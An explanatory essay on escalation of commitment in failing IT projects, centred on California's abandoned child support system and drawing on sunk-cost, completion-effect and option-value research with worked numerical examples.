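# Escalation of commitment in runaway IT projects

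## What escalation of commitment means in an IT project

Escalation of commitment means putting more money, staff or effort into a course of action after evidence appears that it is failing. Psychologists and management researchers have studied the behavior since the 1970s, in settings ranging from business investments to canals and nuclear power plants. Large information technology (IT) projects are especially prone to it. A recurring example in the research is a child support computer system that California began in 1992 and abandoned in 1997.

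### California's child support system

A 1988 federal law required every state to automate child support collection, and the federal government offered to pay 90 percent of the development cost of any system finished by autumn 1995. In 1992 California's Department of Social Services gave Lockheed Martin a $75.5 million contract to build the Statewide Automated Child Support System (SACSS). SACSS was meant to link the district attorneys' offices that handled child support in the state's 58 counties.

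Government Technology's *Big Project Woes Halt Child Support System* reports that state assessors in Fresno, the largest pilot county, found that the software could not handle the office's daily work and that its form generator did not work at all. Other counties stopped using the software. Their staff complained that data appeared in the wrong place and that the program, which had more than 350 screens, was too hard to use.

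The state paid quality-assurance contractors to monitor Lockheed's work, and they repeatedly reported problems with the company's staffing and the software. The California State Auditor's *Health and Welfare Agency* (1998) faults the state for not acting on those warnings adequately or in time. SACSS failed its acceptance test with users, but officials installed it in counties anyway to try to meet the federal deadline. Staff in Santa Cruz County (1998) started looking at other systems around 1996, more than a year before the state gave up, because they increasingly suspected that SACSS might not be viable.

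Meanwhile, the projected cost roughly tripled, from $99 million in 1991 to $260 million by 1996 and $300 million in 1997, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Snags in Tracking Child Support*. In *Cutting Your Losses*, Keil and Montealegre (2000) compare the $260 million with the original $75.5 million contract, which somewhat overstates the growth because well under half of the $260 million was due to go to Lockheed.

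In January 1997 the state hired an outside firm, Logicon, to check the system. Within a month or so Logicon had listed 1,400 problems and said it doubted anyone could ever solve them. In April a State Assembly committee asked in a report "How bad does a particular project need to become" before the state's technology chief, John Thomas Flynn, would consider ending it. About two months before the project ended, Flynn told legislators that "the system we have now does not work." But he also told them the plan was still to correct the system and extend it statewide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Admits Computer Woes as Penalty Deadline Nears*.

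Flynn cancelled the project on November 20, 1997, after ten weeks of negotiations with Lockheed had failed. Direct spending had reached $100 million, and 17 small counties were using the system. Government Technology reported at the time that the final cost could be as high as $345 million. The California State Auditor's *High Risk Update* (2015) gives different final figures of $111 million in project spending and about $1 billion in federal penalties. California incurred the penalties because it had no certified system until 2008. They cannot all be attributed to the decision to persist with SACSS, although every year spent on it delayed the start of its successor.

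The Los Angeles Times' *Snarled Child Support Computer Project Dies* reports that the legislative analyst who examined the project told lawmakers the state had waited too long to cancel it. Flynn answered that a third of the counties had the system running and that he had to take them into account. The agency in charge also disputed the auditor's view that its management decisions had contributed to the failure. Flynn's point gives some reason for caution in 1997, but it does much less to explain why officials rolled out software that had already failed its acceptance test.

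### Runaway projects, escalation and de-escalation

A runaway project is far beyond its budget or schedule and hard to stop or redirect. *De-Escalating IT Projects*, an article in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, puts the overrun at two or three times the plan or more in many cases. California's Statewide Automated Child Support System (SACSS) fits this description.

Escalation is what people do about a runaway project, not the condition of the project. *Why Software Projects Escalate* (Keil, Mann and Rai, 2000) defines it as continuing a troubled project instead of abandoning or redirecting it. A project is troubled if it has a significant problem with cost, schedule, functionality or quality, so escalation can begin while the project is still within budget, for example if the software keeps failing its tests. An overrun does not prove escalation, because some late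 and expensive projects are still worth finishing.

The older definition of escalation was continued commitment in spite of negative feedback, which seems to require that the person deciding has received the feedback. Keil and colleagues dropped that requirement. Escalation occurs, in their definition, when bad news exists somewhere in the organization and the organization fails to act on it properly. This can happen because subordinates keep the news from their superiors (the mum effect) or because superiors hear it and ignore or discount it (the deaf effect). An executive who approves another year of funding without knowing of any trouble can therefore be part of an escalation. The researchers excluded seven projects from their data as outside the definition, because the auditor reporting each case believed that nobody else in the organization had noticed any trouble.

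The two agencies running SACSS seem to have ignored bad news more than they were denied it, since their own contractors had told them what was wrong. It is less clear what legislators were told. Elaine Alquist, who chaired the Assembly committee, complained that neither the state nor Lockheed had told them how bad things were, either in February 1997 or at a hearing that October.

De-escalation, the reverse of escalation, means ending a failing course of action or redirecting it to a smaller or different plan. Keil and Robey (1999), in *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects*, treat turning a project around and sensibly abandoning it as two outcomes of the same process. A project that is still running can count as de-escalated because the commitment in question is to a particular plan, and an organization can give up the plan and keep the goal. Managers might redefine the project, or break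 off a manageable piece and build only that.

A revised schedule and a new budget for the same plan are not a change of course, even when managers call them a new direction. The repair plan that Flynn described to legislators in 1997 would have kept the state committed to SACSS. California changed course after the cancellation. It still aimed to automate child support, but the legislature told counties to move to one of four interim systems, all built on systems that individual counties already had. The California State Auditor's *Automated Child Support System* (1998) judged the selection process reasonable, given the time and resources available.

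### The replacement project and the incumbent system

SACSS was a replacement project, meaning one to build or install a system in place of an existing one. Organizations also become committed to an incumbent system, the one they already run and depend on, and keep it after it stops serving them well or starts to do harm.

These two commitments call for different decisions. A failing project has not yet delivered much, so stopping it mostly means giving up hoped-for benefits, while continuing it requires somebody to approve more money. An incumbent system is in daily use, so something else has to take over its work as soon as it is switched off, while keeping it may require only a contract renewal. Evidence about one kind of decision does not necessarily apply to the other.

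In practice they are often hard to separate. Britain's Post Office ran its branches on Horizon, a Fujitsu system whose faulty accounts contributed to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of branch operators. It intended to move to a replacement, New Branch IT, before its contract with Fujitsu ended in March 2025. Significant delays to the replacement became apparent in October 2023, and by then it was too late to buy and install anything else in time, according to the Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025). So the Post Office bought another year of Horizon for an estimated £42 million and set aside a further £21 million for upgrades to its aging technology. It later extended the contract to March 2027, The Independent reported. In June 2026 it had still not signed the contract for replacement software, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing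 Horizon software replacement contract* (2026).

Once an organization starts replacing a system, it has little reason to look for another replacement. If the project then falls behind schedule and managers recognize the delay late, the old system is the only one that works.

California's payroll shows the same effect over a much longer period. The state pays its employees with a system that dates back to the 1970s. An attempt to replace it began in 2004 and ended in suspension in 2013, after a pilot produced payroll errors; the State Auditor puts the amount spent at $262 million. The old system is still in service. In 2025 the state recovered more than $8.5 million that departments had overpaid to staff, and it does not expect to finish the next replacement until 2030, according to Government Technology's *California Wants to Fix Its Payroll System, but It Won't Be Quick*. (Not all of the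 overpayment is the software's fault. The state pays people before the month is over, so late changes miss the payroll run.)

The influence also runs the other way, because a bad existing system makes it harder to give up on its replacement. The Senate Office of Oversight and Outcomes' *Crash Course*, a review of the payroll failure for California legislators, notes that a dwindling group of specialists near retirement age kept the old system going, and that it had to be replaced. That was a good argument for replacing the system, but people can easily mistake it for an argument for continuing the failing project when no other replacement is in sight.

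### Why software is prone to escalation

Progress on software is harder to see than progress on a bridge. Keil and colleagues point out that because software is intangible, superiors find it hard to monitor the people building it, and those people may not know how much is left themselves. Programmers' estimates of how much is finished tend to rise steadily to about 90 percent and then barely move. In some cases, teams have reported a project as 90 percent complete for half of its duration. Keil and colleagues call this the "90% complete" syndrome, and it matters for escalation because a project that seems nearly done is hard to stop.

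Requirements also change during a project. The federal government issued its final requirements for child support systems about a year after California had awarded the SACSS contract. The state then widened the project to suit its very different counties, and changes in state law added more requirements. Such changes raise the cost, and they also give people an innocent explanation for almost any overrun. Lockheed blamed the counties for their many change requests, and state officials blamed the federal government for its deadlines and for making them adapt a system from another state. These complaints had some truth, but if each delay has an outside cause, people can go on believing that the project itself is sound.

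Whether software seems finished depends on how progress is measured. SACSS was "installed" in Fresno but could not do the office's daily work. An official who counted contract documents delivered or counties connected would have reached very different conclusions from one who counted cases handled correctly. Bill Otterbeck, a project manager in Alameda County, judged the system by whether staff could trust the data, since an error might leave a parent unpaid.

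### From Staw to Keil

Modern research on escalation usually starts from a 1976 role-playing study of investment decisions by the organizational researcher Barry Staw. Staw built on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. Other researchers failed to reproduce his result under similar conditions, and rival explanations followed. In 1986 Glen Whyte proposed that prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options, explained escalation better because it predicts that people facing a certain loss will gamble to avoid it.

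Escalation researchers came to IT late. Trade journalists were writing about "runaway systems" by the end of the 1980s, but with little connection to the psychological research. Mark Keil, an information systems researcher at Georgia State University, did the most to join the two. *Understanding Runaway Information Technology Projects* (Keil, Mixon and colleagues, 1994) reported experiments in more than one culture testing whether escalation occurs in IT settings. *Pulling the plug* (Keil, 1995) described the IT project that "seems to take on a life of its own," absorbing resources without reaching its objective. Helga Drummond's 1996 book added a detailed case study of Taurus, a failed share-settlement system in London. By the end of the decade Keil and Robey were studying how organizations get out of escalating projects, and Keil, Mann and Rai estimated from a survey that 30 to 40 percent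 of IT projects escalate to some degree.

Besides the mum and deaf effects, this research offers several explanations for why people continue:

- The sunk-cost effect is a greater willingness to continue because of what the organization has already spent.
- The completion effect is a greater willingness to continue because the goal seems near.
- Self-justification means continuing in order to show oneself or others that an earlier decision was right.
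- An agency problem exists when a manager's interests conflict with those of the organization and the manager knows more about the project than anyone above.
- Where nobody has agreed on what would count as failure, nobody is in a position to declare it.

Switching costs and status quo bias also matter when a system is already in place. Switching costs are the one-off costs of moving to another system, including retraining and disruption, and they can be a good reason to keep the current one. Status quo bias is a preference for the present arrangement beyond what its merits justify.

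## When continuing is a mistake: the calculation

Managers who continue a project that later fails have not necessarily made a mistake. Judging their decision requires comparing what they could expect from continuing with what they could expect from stopping. Under the forward-looking rule economists use, managers should continue only if the chance of success times the value of the finished system exceeds the remaining cost, and no alternative is better. The alternative might be a cheaper package or a few more years with the existing system.

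Money already spent should not enter the calculation, because the organization cannot get it back whether it continues or stops. Arkes and Blumer, psychologists who published a classic set of experiments on sunk costs in 1985, quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get a million tons of steel and concrete into the ground before opponents noticed, expecting that nobody would then stop construction. They call this reasoning irrational, however compelling it may seem. The executive was partly right, because steel already in the ground lowers the cost of finishing a plant, and the calculation should include that lower cost.

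### An invented project

Take an invented project, with all amounts in millions of dollars. A company has spent 60 on a replacement system and needs another 25 to finish it. The system will be worth 50 if it works and nothing if it does not. There is no salvage value, and the chance that the system works is 40 percent. Committing the full 25 is then worth

0.4 × 50 − 25 = −5

so the company should stop. Finishing would make sense only if the chance of success were above 50 percent.

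The 60 already spent is no reason to stop, either. If the chance of success were 70 percent, finishing would be worth 0.7 × 50 − 25 = +10. The company should then go ahead, even though starting the project would have been a mistake, because the total cost would be 85 for a system worth at most 50.

Counted from the beginning of the project, stopping means a certain loss of 60, while continuing offers a 40 percent chance of cutting the loss to 35 and a 60 percent chance of raising it to 85. Prospect theory predicts that many people will take that gamble, even though the average loss from continuing is 65.

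Stopping can also cost money, sometimes a lot. If the company had to pay a supplier 6 to get out of the contract, finishing at −5 would be better than cancelling at −6. *Rational Escalation* (Chulkov, 2007) cites the Expo 86 world's fair in Vancouver, where cancellation would have cost a reported $80 million by April 1984. At the Shoreham nuclear plant in New York, starting up the reactor destroyed its salvage value and created a decontamination bill, which together raised the cost of stopping by at least $200 million.

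The answer also depends on whose money is counted. If a sponsor paid 90 percent of the cost, as the federal government offered to do for California's child support system, the invented company would pay only 2.5 of the remaining 25 and would gain 17.5 by finishing. Counting the sponsor's money, finishing still loses 5.

### Paying to find out

Most real projects offer a choice between stopping and committing everything. Suppose the first 3 of the remaining 25 pays for a test that reveals whether the system will work. If it will, the company spends the other 22 and gets a system worth 50. If it will not, the company stops. Testing first is worth

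0.4 × (50 − 22) − 3 = +8.2

so the company should continue for one stage, even though committing the full 25 would be wrong. The gain is an example of option value, which is what it is worth to spend a little now in order to learn more before deciding. The name comes from finance, where a call option gives its holder the right to buy a share without the obligation to do so.

The test has to come early enough to save money. If the company could learn the answer only after spending 17 of the 25, testing would be worth slightly less than stopping at once. Software projects run this risk when the team first tries out the whole system near the end. The test also has to be reasonably reliable. If it is right 80 percent of the time, testing first is worth only +3.3.

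This calculation assumes that managers know the chance of success is 40 percent. If a status report puts it at 70 percent, committing the full 25 looks worth +10 when it is worth −5. The executive who approves the money has applied the rule correctly to a false number. Testing first is better at either figure, because the company has to spend the 3 anyway if it wants the system, and a failed test saves 22. The inflated report is therefore harmful mainly because it leads people to think they can skip the test.

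### Extreme cost overruns

The estimate of the cost still to come may be just as unreliable. The largest study of this problem, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), uses data on 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half from private sources and half from US federal agencies. Of these, 4,677 had the data needed to compare the actual cost with the estimate in the final business case.

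The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, and overruns were about as common as underruns. But the mean was 1.8, because a minority of projects went far over budget. In the worst case, a small workflow job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

Above twice the estimate, the overruns follow a power law, in which extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. Flyvbjerg and colleagues count 495 projects in this range, about 11 percent of those with cost data. (They give the share as 26.5 percent, which may refer only to projects that ran over.) They estimate the exponent at 2.3, which implies that about 41 percent of the projects that reach double their estimate go on to reach four times, and about 41 percent of those reach eight times.

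They suggest that the cause is the dependence between parts of an IT system, which lets trouble in one part spread to others. They simulated a system with 300 components, about half of which had no links to others, while one had links to 75. They then made one random component run over budget and pass the overrun along its links. The overruns in the 5,000 simulated projects also followed a power law. This shows that the mechanism could work, but they did not test it on real projects. If they are right, adding up separate estimates for each remaining piece of work will miss the main risk.

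Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to take part, and those firms kept good records, so other organizations may do worse. The data also leave out terminated projects, such as California's child support system. The ratios cover whole projects, and the researchers had no data on when the overruns occurred, so readers can't use the ratios to work out how far the second half of a troubled project will exceed its estimate.

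For the invented project, suppose there is a one-in-six chance that the 22 needed after the test will triple to 66, which raises the average cost of that work to 29.3. Committing to everything is then worth 0.4 × 50 − 3 − 29.3 = −12.3, and testing first is worth 0.4 × (50 − 29.3) − 3 = +5.3. The one-in-six figure is also invented. It is higher than the fitted curve would suggest for projects in general, where only about 6 percent at least tripled in cost, because a project that has spent 60 without establishing whether its software works is presumably at greater risk than average. At 6 percent, committing to everything would be worth −7.6 and testing first +7.1.

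The test in this example shows whether the system will work but not what it will cost. If the company could also find out whether the cost would triple before it spent any of the 22, it would refuse to pay 66 for something worth 50, and the value of testing first would rise to +6.3.

### The case that much persistence is rational

Several researchers have argued that much of what looks like escalation is sensible behavior under uncertainty. Michael Bowen, a management researcher, makes the most radical version of this argument. Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues explain in *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon* that information can show a project is failing only if the decision-maker has a credible standard, set beforehand, to compare it with. Without one, critics cannot establish that anyone made an error. Bowen argued that the people in the early experiments and the managers in the case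 studies faced a dilemma with ambiguous evidence. The researchers who studied them called the project "failing" and the outcome "uncertain" without explaining how it could be both.

In *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action*, Bowen (1987) tested this idea on 208 students making investment decisions. They reinvested more when feedback was ambiguous and stopped when they saw it as clearly negative. Having decision criteria also reduced reinvestment after poor results. In *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality On Escalation of Commitment*, Hantula and Bragger (1999) found similar results when people allocated money to market a software product. Everyone eventually received bad news, but only those whose earlier feedback had been ambiguous increased their spending. Having a standard to judge by weakened this effect.

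These experiments weaken the claim that people simply cannot stop, but they don't show that the people who continued were right to. Unclear feedback leaves more to learn, which can be a reason to continue only if the next report will be clearer than the last.

Expo 86 shows how difficult the argument is to settle in practice. Its final budget projected a loss of $311 million, and Jerry Ross and Barry Staw made it a textbook case of escalation. William Bennett, the provincial premier who kept it going, told Radzicki and colleagues that the operating loss was the wrong measure because the fair was also meant to attract tourists, promote trade and develop the site. A 1982 estimate put the additional effect on the provincial economy at $970 million, but that figure came from tourist revenue and jobs, which are not the same as a net gain. Bennett's goals may well have been sincere, but if nobody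 wrote down in advance how much tourism would justify how large a loss, people could defend or attack almost any result afterwards.

A second argument relies on option value. Mark Keil and Joan Flatto used it to reinterpret IT escalation in 1999, and in 2006 Amrit Tiwana, Keil and Robert Fichman published a study of managers in 123 firms. According to Iowa State University's *Getting real about biz options* (2007), they found that some managers who stick with troubled projects are responding rationally to the options those projects contain, such as the chance to expand a system later or use it for something else.

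Chulkov models this argument. In each period, the manager can stop, commit to finishing, or pay for another signal about whether the project will succeed. In his simulations, a manager who considers the option to stop later often continues after bad news, even when the expected value of simply finishing is negative. On average, this manager does better than one who stops as soon as that value falls below zero. Some bad projects last longer, but the company saves more by not cancelling good ones. The invented project has the same structure, with an expected value of −5 for finishing and +8.2 for testing first.

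Desai and Chulkov (2009), in *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, warn that companies that try too hard to stamp out escalation will cancel projects that would have succeeded. They also doubt that as many as 40 percent of IT projects involve irrational errors. The warning is reasonable, but the second point is weak because such errors can be common. Their own review also includes cases where continuing is rational for the manager but bad for the firm.

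The third argument is that past spending can carry information. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that reacting to sunk costs can be rational for reasons of information, reputation, or limited time and money. Their reasoning about information, quoted at length in the essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, concerns projects whose total cost is unknown. Past spending on such a project is informative unless the chance that the next million dollars will finish the job stays exactly constant as spending grows. If that chance rises, a large past outlay suggests that the project is nearly finished, and if it falls, the same outlay is a bad sign.

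This point is correct, and it makes the usual advice to ignore sunk costs slightly too simple. But for IT projects already far over budget, the same point seems to favor stopping. Under the power law that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted, a project that has reached twice its estimate will typically need another 1.4 times the original budget to finish, and one that has reached four times its estimate will typically need another 2.8 times. These are medians from completed projects, so they are only a rough guide. Even so, they suggest that the more a runaway project has overspent, the more it probably still needs.

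Baliga and Ely's *Mnemonomics* (2011) adds that an investor who has forgotten the original forecast can infer from a large past investment that the project once looked valuable. Organizations forget, especially when staff leave, but they can usually look up the old business case, which will not include the bad news since then.

### What option value justifies

The options argument is sound, but it justifies less than its supporters sometimes suggest. The value in the example is +8.2 only because the company stops if the test fails. If managers will continue whatever the result, the test is worth nothing and the value goes back to −5. Likewise, the manager in Chulkov's model never pays for a signal unless some possible run of results would lead to cancellation.

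Option value cannot justify paying for a test and then ignoring the answer, as California's officials did with their acceptance test.

The calculation also shows when to stop buying tests. If the system fails the 80 percent reliable test, the chance that it will work drops from 40 percent to about 14 percent. A second test of the same quality, again for 3 of the remaining money, would be worth −2.7, even though a pass would bring the chance back up to 40 percent, so the company should stop after the first failure. A manager who asks for "one more quarter to see" after each bad result is asking for open-ended funding, even though the request is phrased as an option.

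In the example, testing first remains better than stopping at once unless the company would ignore a failed test more than about 62 percent of the time. Chulkov accepts that the simple rule, which disregards option value, may be safer where managers gain from continuing or do not bear the full cost of being wrong. Imposing it would cost the invented company 8.2, which is expensive if the managers are trustworthy. A cheaper safeguard is to set a stopping rule before paying for the test, naming the result that will end the project, provided that people keep to it.

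Fichman, Keil and Tiwana stress that an option's theoretical value becomes real only if managers run the project so as to realize it. There is also some reason to distrust options that managers identify late. In a follow-up study of managers in 88 large firms, Tiwana, Keil and others found that managers took real options seriously mainly when a project's measurable benefits looked poor, Iowa State University reports. Tiwana saw this as a rational search for ways out of trouble, but one would also expect it from people looking for a reason to carry on. A manager has a much better case for continuing if they wrote down the option before the trouble started.

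### Judging a decision after it has failed

In hindsight, a failed project's warnings stand out and its encouraging signs look foolish. Researchers also tend to choose spectacular failures for case studies. They rarely write up similar projects that recovered after such warnings as cases of escalation, so readers cannot see how often persistence succeeded.

The invented company would be open to this kind of criticism even if it did everything right. If it tests first, there is a 60 percent chance that it will spend another 3 and get no system. If the test succeeds, the cost may still triple. Suppose the company discovers this after spending the 22, when it needs another 44 to finish. It should pay, because the finished system will be worth 50. By then it will have spent 129, and an auditor could easily present this history as a textbook escalation, although every decision since the first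 60 was correct. A mistaken decision can also turn out well by luck. A company that commits the full 25 at a 40 percent chance of success may get its system anyway, and its managers may then get credit for their persistence.

In their study of Expo 86, Ross and Staw asked whether something really draws people into failing projects, or whether researchers attach explanations afterwards to reasonable decisions that turned out badly. Most management researchers have assumed that something does draw people in, according to Chulkov, who built the model to support the other explanation.

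Telling a mistake from a bet that failed requires knowing what the decision-makers knew and estimated at the time. The most useful evidence is a dated record of the estimated chance of success, remaining cost and value of the system, preferably from someone with no stake in the answer. It also helps to know whether those estimates changed when bad news came in.

In one of Keil's case studies, a computer company he called CompuSys worked from 1981 to 1992 on Config, a program to help its sales staff put together orders without mistakes. Chulkov counts fourteen signals about the project, including nine negative ones, eight of them in a row. Yet three financial analyses found that it would be very profitable, with a net present value (future gains minus costs in today's money) of $43.2 million in 1982, $55.7 million in 1985 and $41.1 million in 1987. Based on those numbers, continuing was the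 right decision each time. But the last estimate is only about $2 million below the first. Some of the bad news may have come after 1987. If not, the analysts seem not to have taken it into account, and the error would lie more in the estimates than in the decision to act on them.

A single outcome is very weak evidence of whether an estimate was honest, but a company can check its estimates against a series of outcomes. If it gives each of ten projects a 70 percent chance of success and those estimates are accurate, four or fewer will succeed only about one time in twenty. Few organizations keep the records needed for this check.

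Experimenters can avoid much of this difficulty by giving everyone the same remaining cost, chance of success and value for the finished system, and changing only the amount already spent. If people are then more willing to continue after spending 60 than after spending 6, the project's prospects cannot explain the difference.

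## Money already spent and nearness to completion

The most familiar explanation for why people carry on with failing projects is that they have already spent money on them. Another is that the projects seem nearly finished. The two explanations are hard to separate because spending and progress usually rise together.

### Arkes and Blumer's experiments

Arkes and Blumer's *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985) reports ten experiments. In most of them, college students answered one question about an imaginary choice. In the first, students imagined buying a $100 ticket for a ski weekend in Michigan and then a $50 ticket for one in Wisconsin, which they expected to enjoy more. The trips turned out to be on the same weekend, and the students could not sell or return either ticket. Only 28 of 61 students chose Wisconsin, although the money was spent whichever trip they chose.

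This evidence is weaker than it looks. In a later version of the question, the students had won a free trip on the radio, and 44 of 86 still chose Michigan, the trip with the higher price. They had no sunk cost, so some may have taken the price as a sign of a better trip. When Arkes and Blumer put the original question to another 181 students, only about a third chose Michigan. Studying economics made no difference, even for a class that had covered sunk costs that semester.

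Arkes and Blumer also ran a field experiment with real money. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at Ohio University's theater were randomly charged either the full $15 or $2 or $7 less. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The difference was only just significant in this first half of the season and disappeared in the second. The $7 discount also had no more effect than the $2 one.

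The experiment closest to an IT project involved an airline company building a plane that radar could not detect. One group of students imagined that, as the company's president, they had invested $10 million and that the project was 90 percent complete. A rival then started selling another such plane that was much faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 (85 percent) would have spent the last 10 percent of the research funds to finish their own plane. A second group imagined that work had not started and that an employee had suggested using the last $1 million of the research funds to develop such a plane. Only 10 of 60 (17 percent) agreed.

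The groups differed in more than their sunk costs. The first was asked to finish a $10 million plane and the second to build one for $1 million, which might sound inferior. Arkes and Blumer therefore ran another version in which the new plane would cost $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed. But that group had to pay about ten times as much as the first group to get its plane. In every version, the students with a sunk cost were also told that the work was 90 percent complete, so the scenario cannot show whether the money spent or the nearness to completion made them continue.

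Other students estimated the plane's chance of financial success, and the average was 41 out of 100 among those who had already invested and 34 among those who had not. So a sunk cost may also distort the estimated chance of success used in the calculation. That distortion alone would not change many decisions. In the invented project, raising the chance from 40 to 47 percent improves the value of finishing only from −5 to −1.5. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether optimism led people to continue or deciding to continue made them optimistic.

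"The Psychology of Sunk Cost" attributes the effect to people's desire not to appear wasteful. In one scenario, students imagined that they had just spent $200,000 modernizing a printing company when a bankrupt competitor offered them an excellent press for $10,000. If they had spent the money on delivery trucks, 77 percent bought the press. If they had spent it on a press of their own, only 53 percent did, although the competitor's press was 50 percent faster and cost half as much to run. The wish to avoid waste kept people from replacing a press they already owned, and it might similarly keep an organization from replacing a recently bought IT system.

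In *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, Zhu and Feldman (2025) repeated three later studies by Arkes on avoiding waste. Two of the results held up, and in one of those studies participants rated minimizing waste as their most important reason.

### Prospect theory and the refusal to accept a loss

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, offers a more general explanation. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, often where they started, rather than by how much money they end up with. They feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Each further dollar gained or lost also matters less than the one before, so a first loss of $100 feels worse than a loss growing from $1,000 to $1,100. On a graph, the theory's value function is therefore steeper for losses than for gains and flattens out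 in both directions.

Because the curve flattens, people will gamble to avoid a sure loss. Suppose someone has put $100 into a venture that is going badly. They can stop, or they can put in another $44 for a 25 percent chance of getting $144 back. The extra $44 returns $36 on average, so continuing is a bad bet that loses another $8. For illustration, let a loss of x dollars feel like −2√x and a gain of x dollars like √x. If the person still measures everything from before the venture began, the two choices feel like this:

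stopping: −2√100 = −20

continuing: 0.75 × (−2√144) + 0.25 × 0 = −18

Continuing feels better, because it offers a chance of getting back to zero, and losing $144 does not feel much worse than losing $100. Now suppose the person accepts that the $100 is gone and measures from there. Stopping then counts as 0, and continuing feels like this:

0.75 × (−2√44) + 0.25 × √100 ≈ −7.4

So they stop. The bet is the same in both cases, and only the reference point has moved.

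Under the forward-looking rule, stopping is worth zero unless there is salvage value or a cancellation cost. The sunk-cost effect distorts this calculation mainly because people who have not accepted the loss count the whole amount already spent as a cost of stopping.

Prospect theory also includes a certainty effect, in which people give extra weight to outcomes that are certain. Arkes and Blumer point out that cancelling a project makes the loss certain, while continuing leaves at least a slim chance of avoiding it. They cite a 1956 study of racetrack betting, which found that long shots were most popular in the last race of the day, when many bettors were behind and had one more chance to get even.

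Unlike self-justification, this account can also apply to people who did not start the project. A new manager who thinks of the project's history as a loss should be tempted to gamble too. Arkes and Blumer's results give this some support. When they described the plane project as another company's, 64 percent of students still recommended finishing it, compared with 5 percent who recommended starting it. The share who continued was higher, at 85 percent, when students imagined being president themselves, so responsibility may add to the effect.

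Prospect theory best explains the behavior of people who think they can still get even. It is less convincing for projects that have already lost more than they could ever recover, as many runaway projects have. With the curve above, the person would refuse the $44 bet after losing $25 and accept it after losing $36, but refuse it again after losing $400, because even a win would leave them $300 down. In the invented project, where success would only cut the loss from 60 to 35, someone with this curve would not continue unless the certainty effect also influenced them.

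### Separating progress from spending

Unlike the wish to get even, the completion effect does not depend on how much the project has cost so far.

Howard Garland's experiments in 1990 found that people's willingness to put more money into a project rose steadily with the share of its budget already spent. This looked like strong evidence for the sunk-cost effect, but a project that has used 90 percent of its budget also sounds 90 percent finished. In 1993 Donald Conlon and Garland varied spending and progress separately in a scenario about a research and development project, and progress seemed to drive the decision to continue. *Too Close to Quit* (1998), their follow-up, also found a strong effect of nearness to completion, and no sign of the usual sunk-cost effect, among experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. Garland and Conlon explain this as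 goal substitution, in which finishing the project gradually replaces its original purpose as the goal.

Keil, Truex and Mixon (1995) got a different result in an experiment on an IT project, reported in *The effects of sunk cost and project completion on information technology project escalation*. They asked business students whether to keep funding a project with uncertain prospects, and varied the money spent, the degree of completion, and whether the students had an alternative course of action. Students were more willing to continue when more money had been spent and when the project was closer to completion, while having an alternative weakened escalation. When students explained their decisions, they were more likely to mention the money already spent.

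These experiments give conflicting results on whether sunk costs matter once progress is held constant, but none casts doubt on the effect of progress. In their survey of auditors, Keil and colleagues also found that nearness to completion distinguished escalated projects from others better than the rival explanations did. The students' explanations are a reason not to rely too much on what managers say about their motives. Someone may continue because the end seems near and then defend the decision by pointing to the money spent, which may sound more responsible. The two reasons can also appear together, as in 1981, when Senator Sasser defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, an expensive canal project, by saying that ending it "at this late stage of development" would waste the funds already invested.

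Taking progress into account can be sensible, because a nearly finished project usually costs less to complete. The completion effect is a bias only if people are more willing to continue a project that is closer to completion even when the remaining cost, the chance of success and the value of the system are the same. If an experiment tells people only the percentage complete, they must infer the remaining cost, so some of the effect it measures may be sensible judgment.

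When the completion effect is a bias, it makes people overvalue the finished system, because they count finishing as an achievement in itself. The company in the invented project should stop at −5, but a manager who valued being done at more than 5 would continue. Such a manager might pay to finish a system nobody needs any more, like the students with their obsolete plane. The effect can also lead managers to accept too low an estimate of the remaining cost, because they are less inclined to question a figure that puts the project close to completion.

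Nearness to completion may also affect what managers tell others. *The Consequences of Completion* describes three studies that linked it with decision-makers' willingness to conceal bad news about a project.

### Software that stays 90 percent complete

A software project can get stuck at "90% complete" and seem nearly finished for years, whereas a building project is normally nearly finished only once.

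This can happen without anyone lying. A team usually calculates the percentage complete by dividing the work done by the sum of that work and the work it knows is left. It cannot count faults it has not found yet. Many of these appear only when the team connects the parts of the system or users try it with real data, and fixing them can create new ones.

Suppose a team does 10 units of work each quarter. After nine quarters it has done 90 units, knows of 10 more, and reports that the system is 90 percent complete. In the next quarter it does those 10 units and finds another 10. If this keeps happening, the reports look like this:

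| Quarter | Work done | Work known to be left | Reported progress |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 12 | 120 | 10 | 92% |
| 15 | 150 | 10 | 94% |
| 18 | 180 | 10 | 95% |

In the more than two years after it first reports 90 percent, the team does as much work as it had done up to then, but reported progress rises by only five percentage points. If it finished in quarter 19, it would have reported 90 percent or more for about half the project, as Keil and colleagues say some teams do.

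Suppose each unit of work costs $1 million and the finished system is worth $40 million. At every quarterly review, managers believe that another $10 million will finish the system. If that estimate is right, they should approve the spending. They approve it at every review, each time relying on the same false estimate. By quarter 13 they have spent $40 million since first hearing that the system was 90 percent complete, and by quarter 18 they have spent $90 million.

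Even unbiased managers could make this mistake once or twice, but after that they should doubt the estimate because of the project's record. The completion effect makes it harder to act on that doubt, because the end seems as close at each review as it did at the last, and giving up seems just as unappealing. Sunk costs meanwhile grow, so any sunk-cost effect adds to the pressure to continue.

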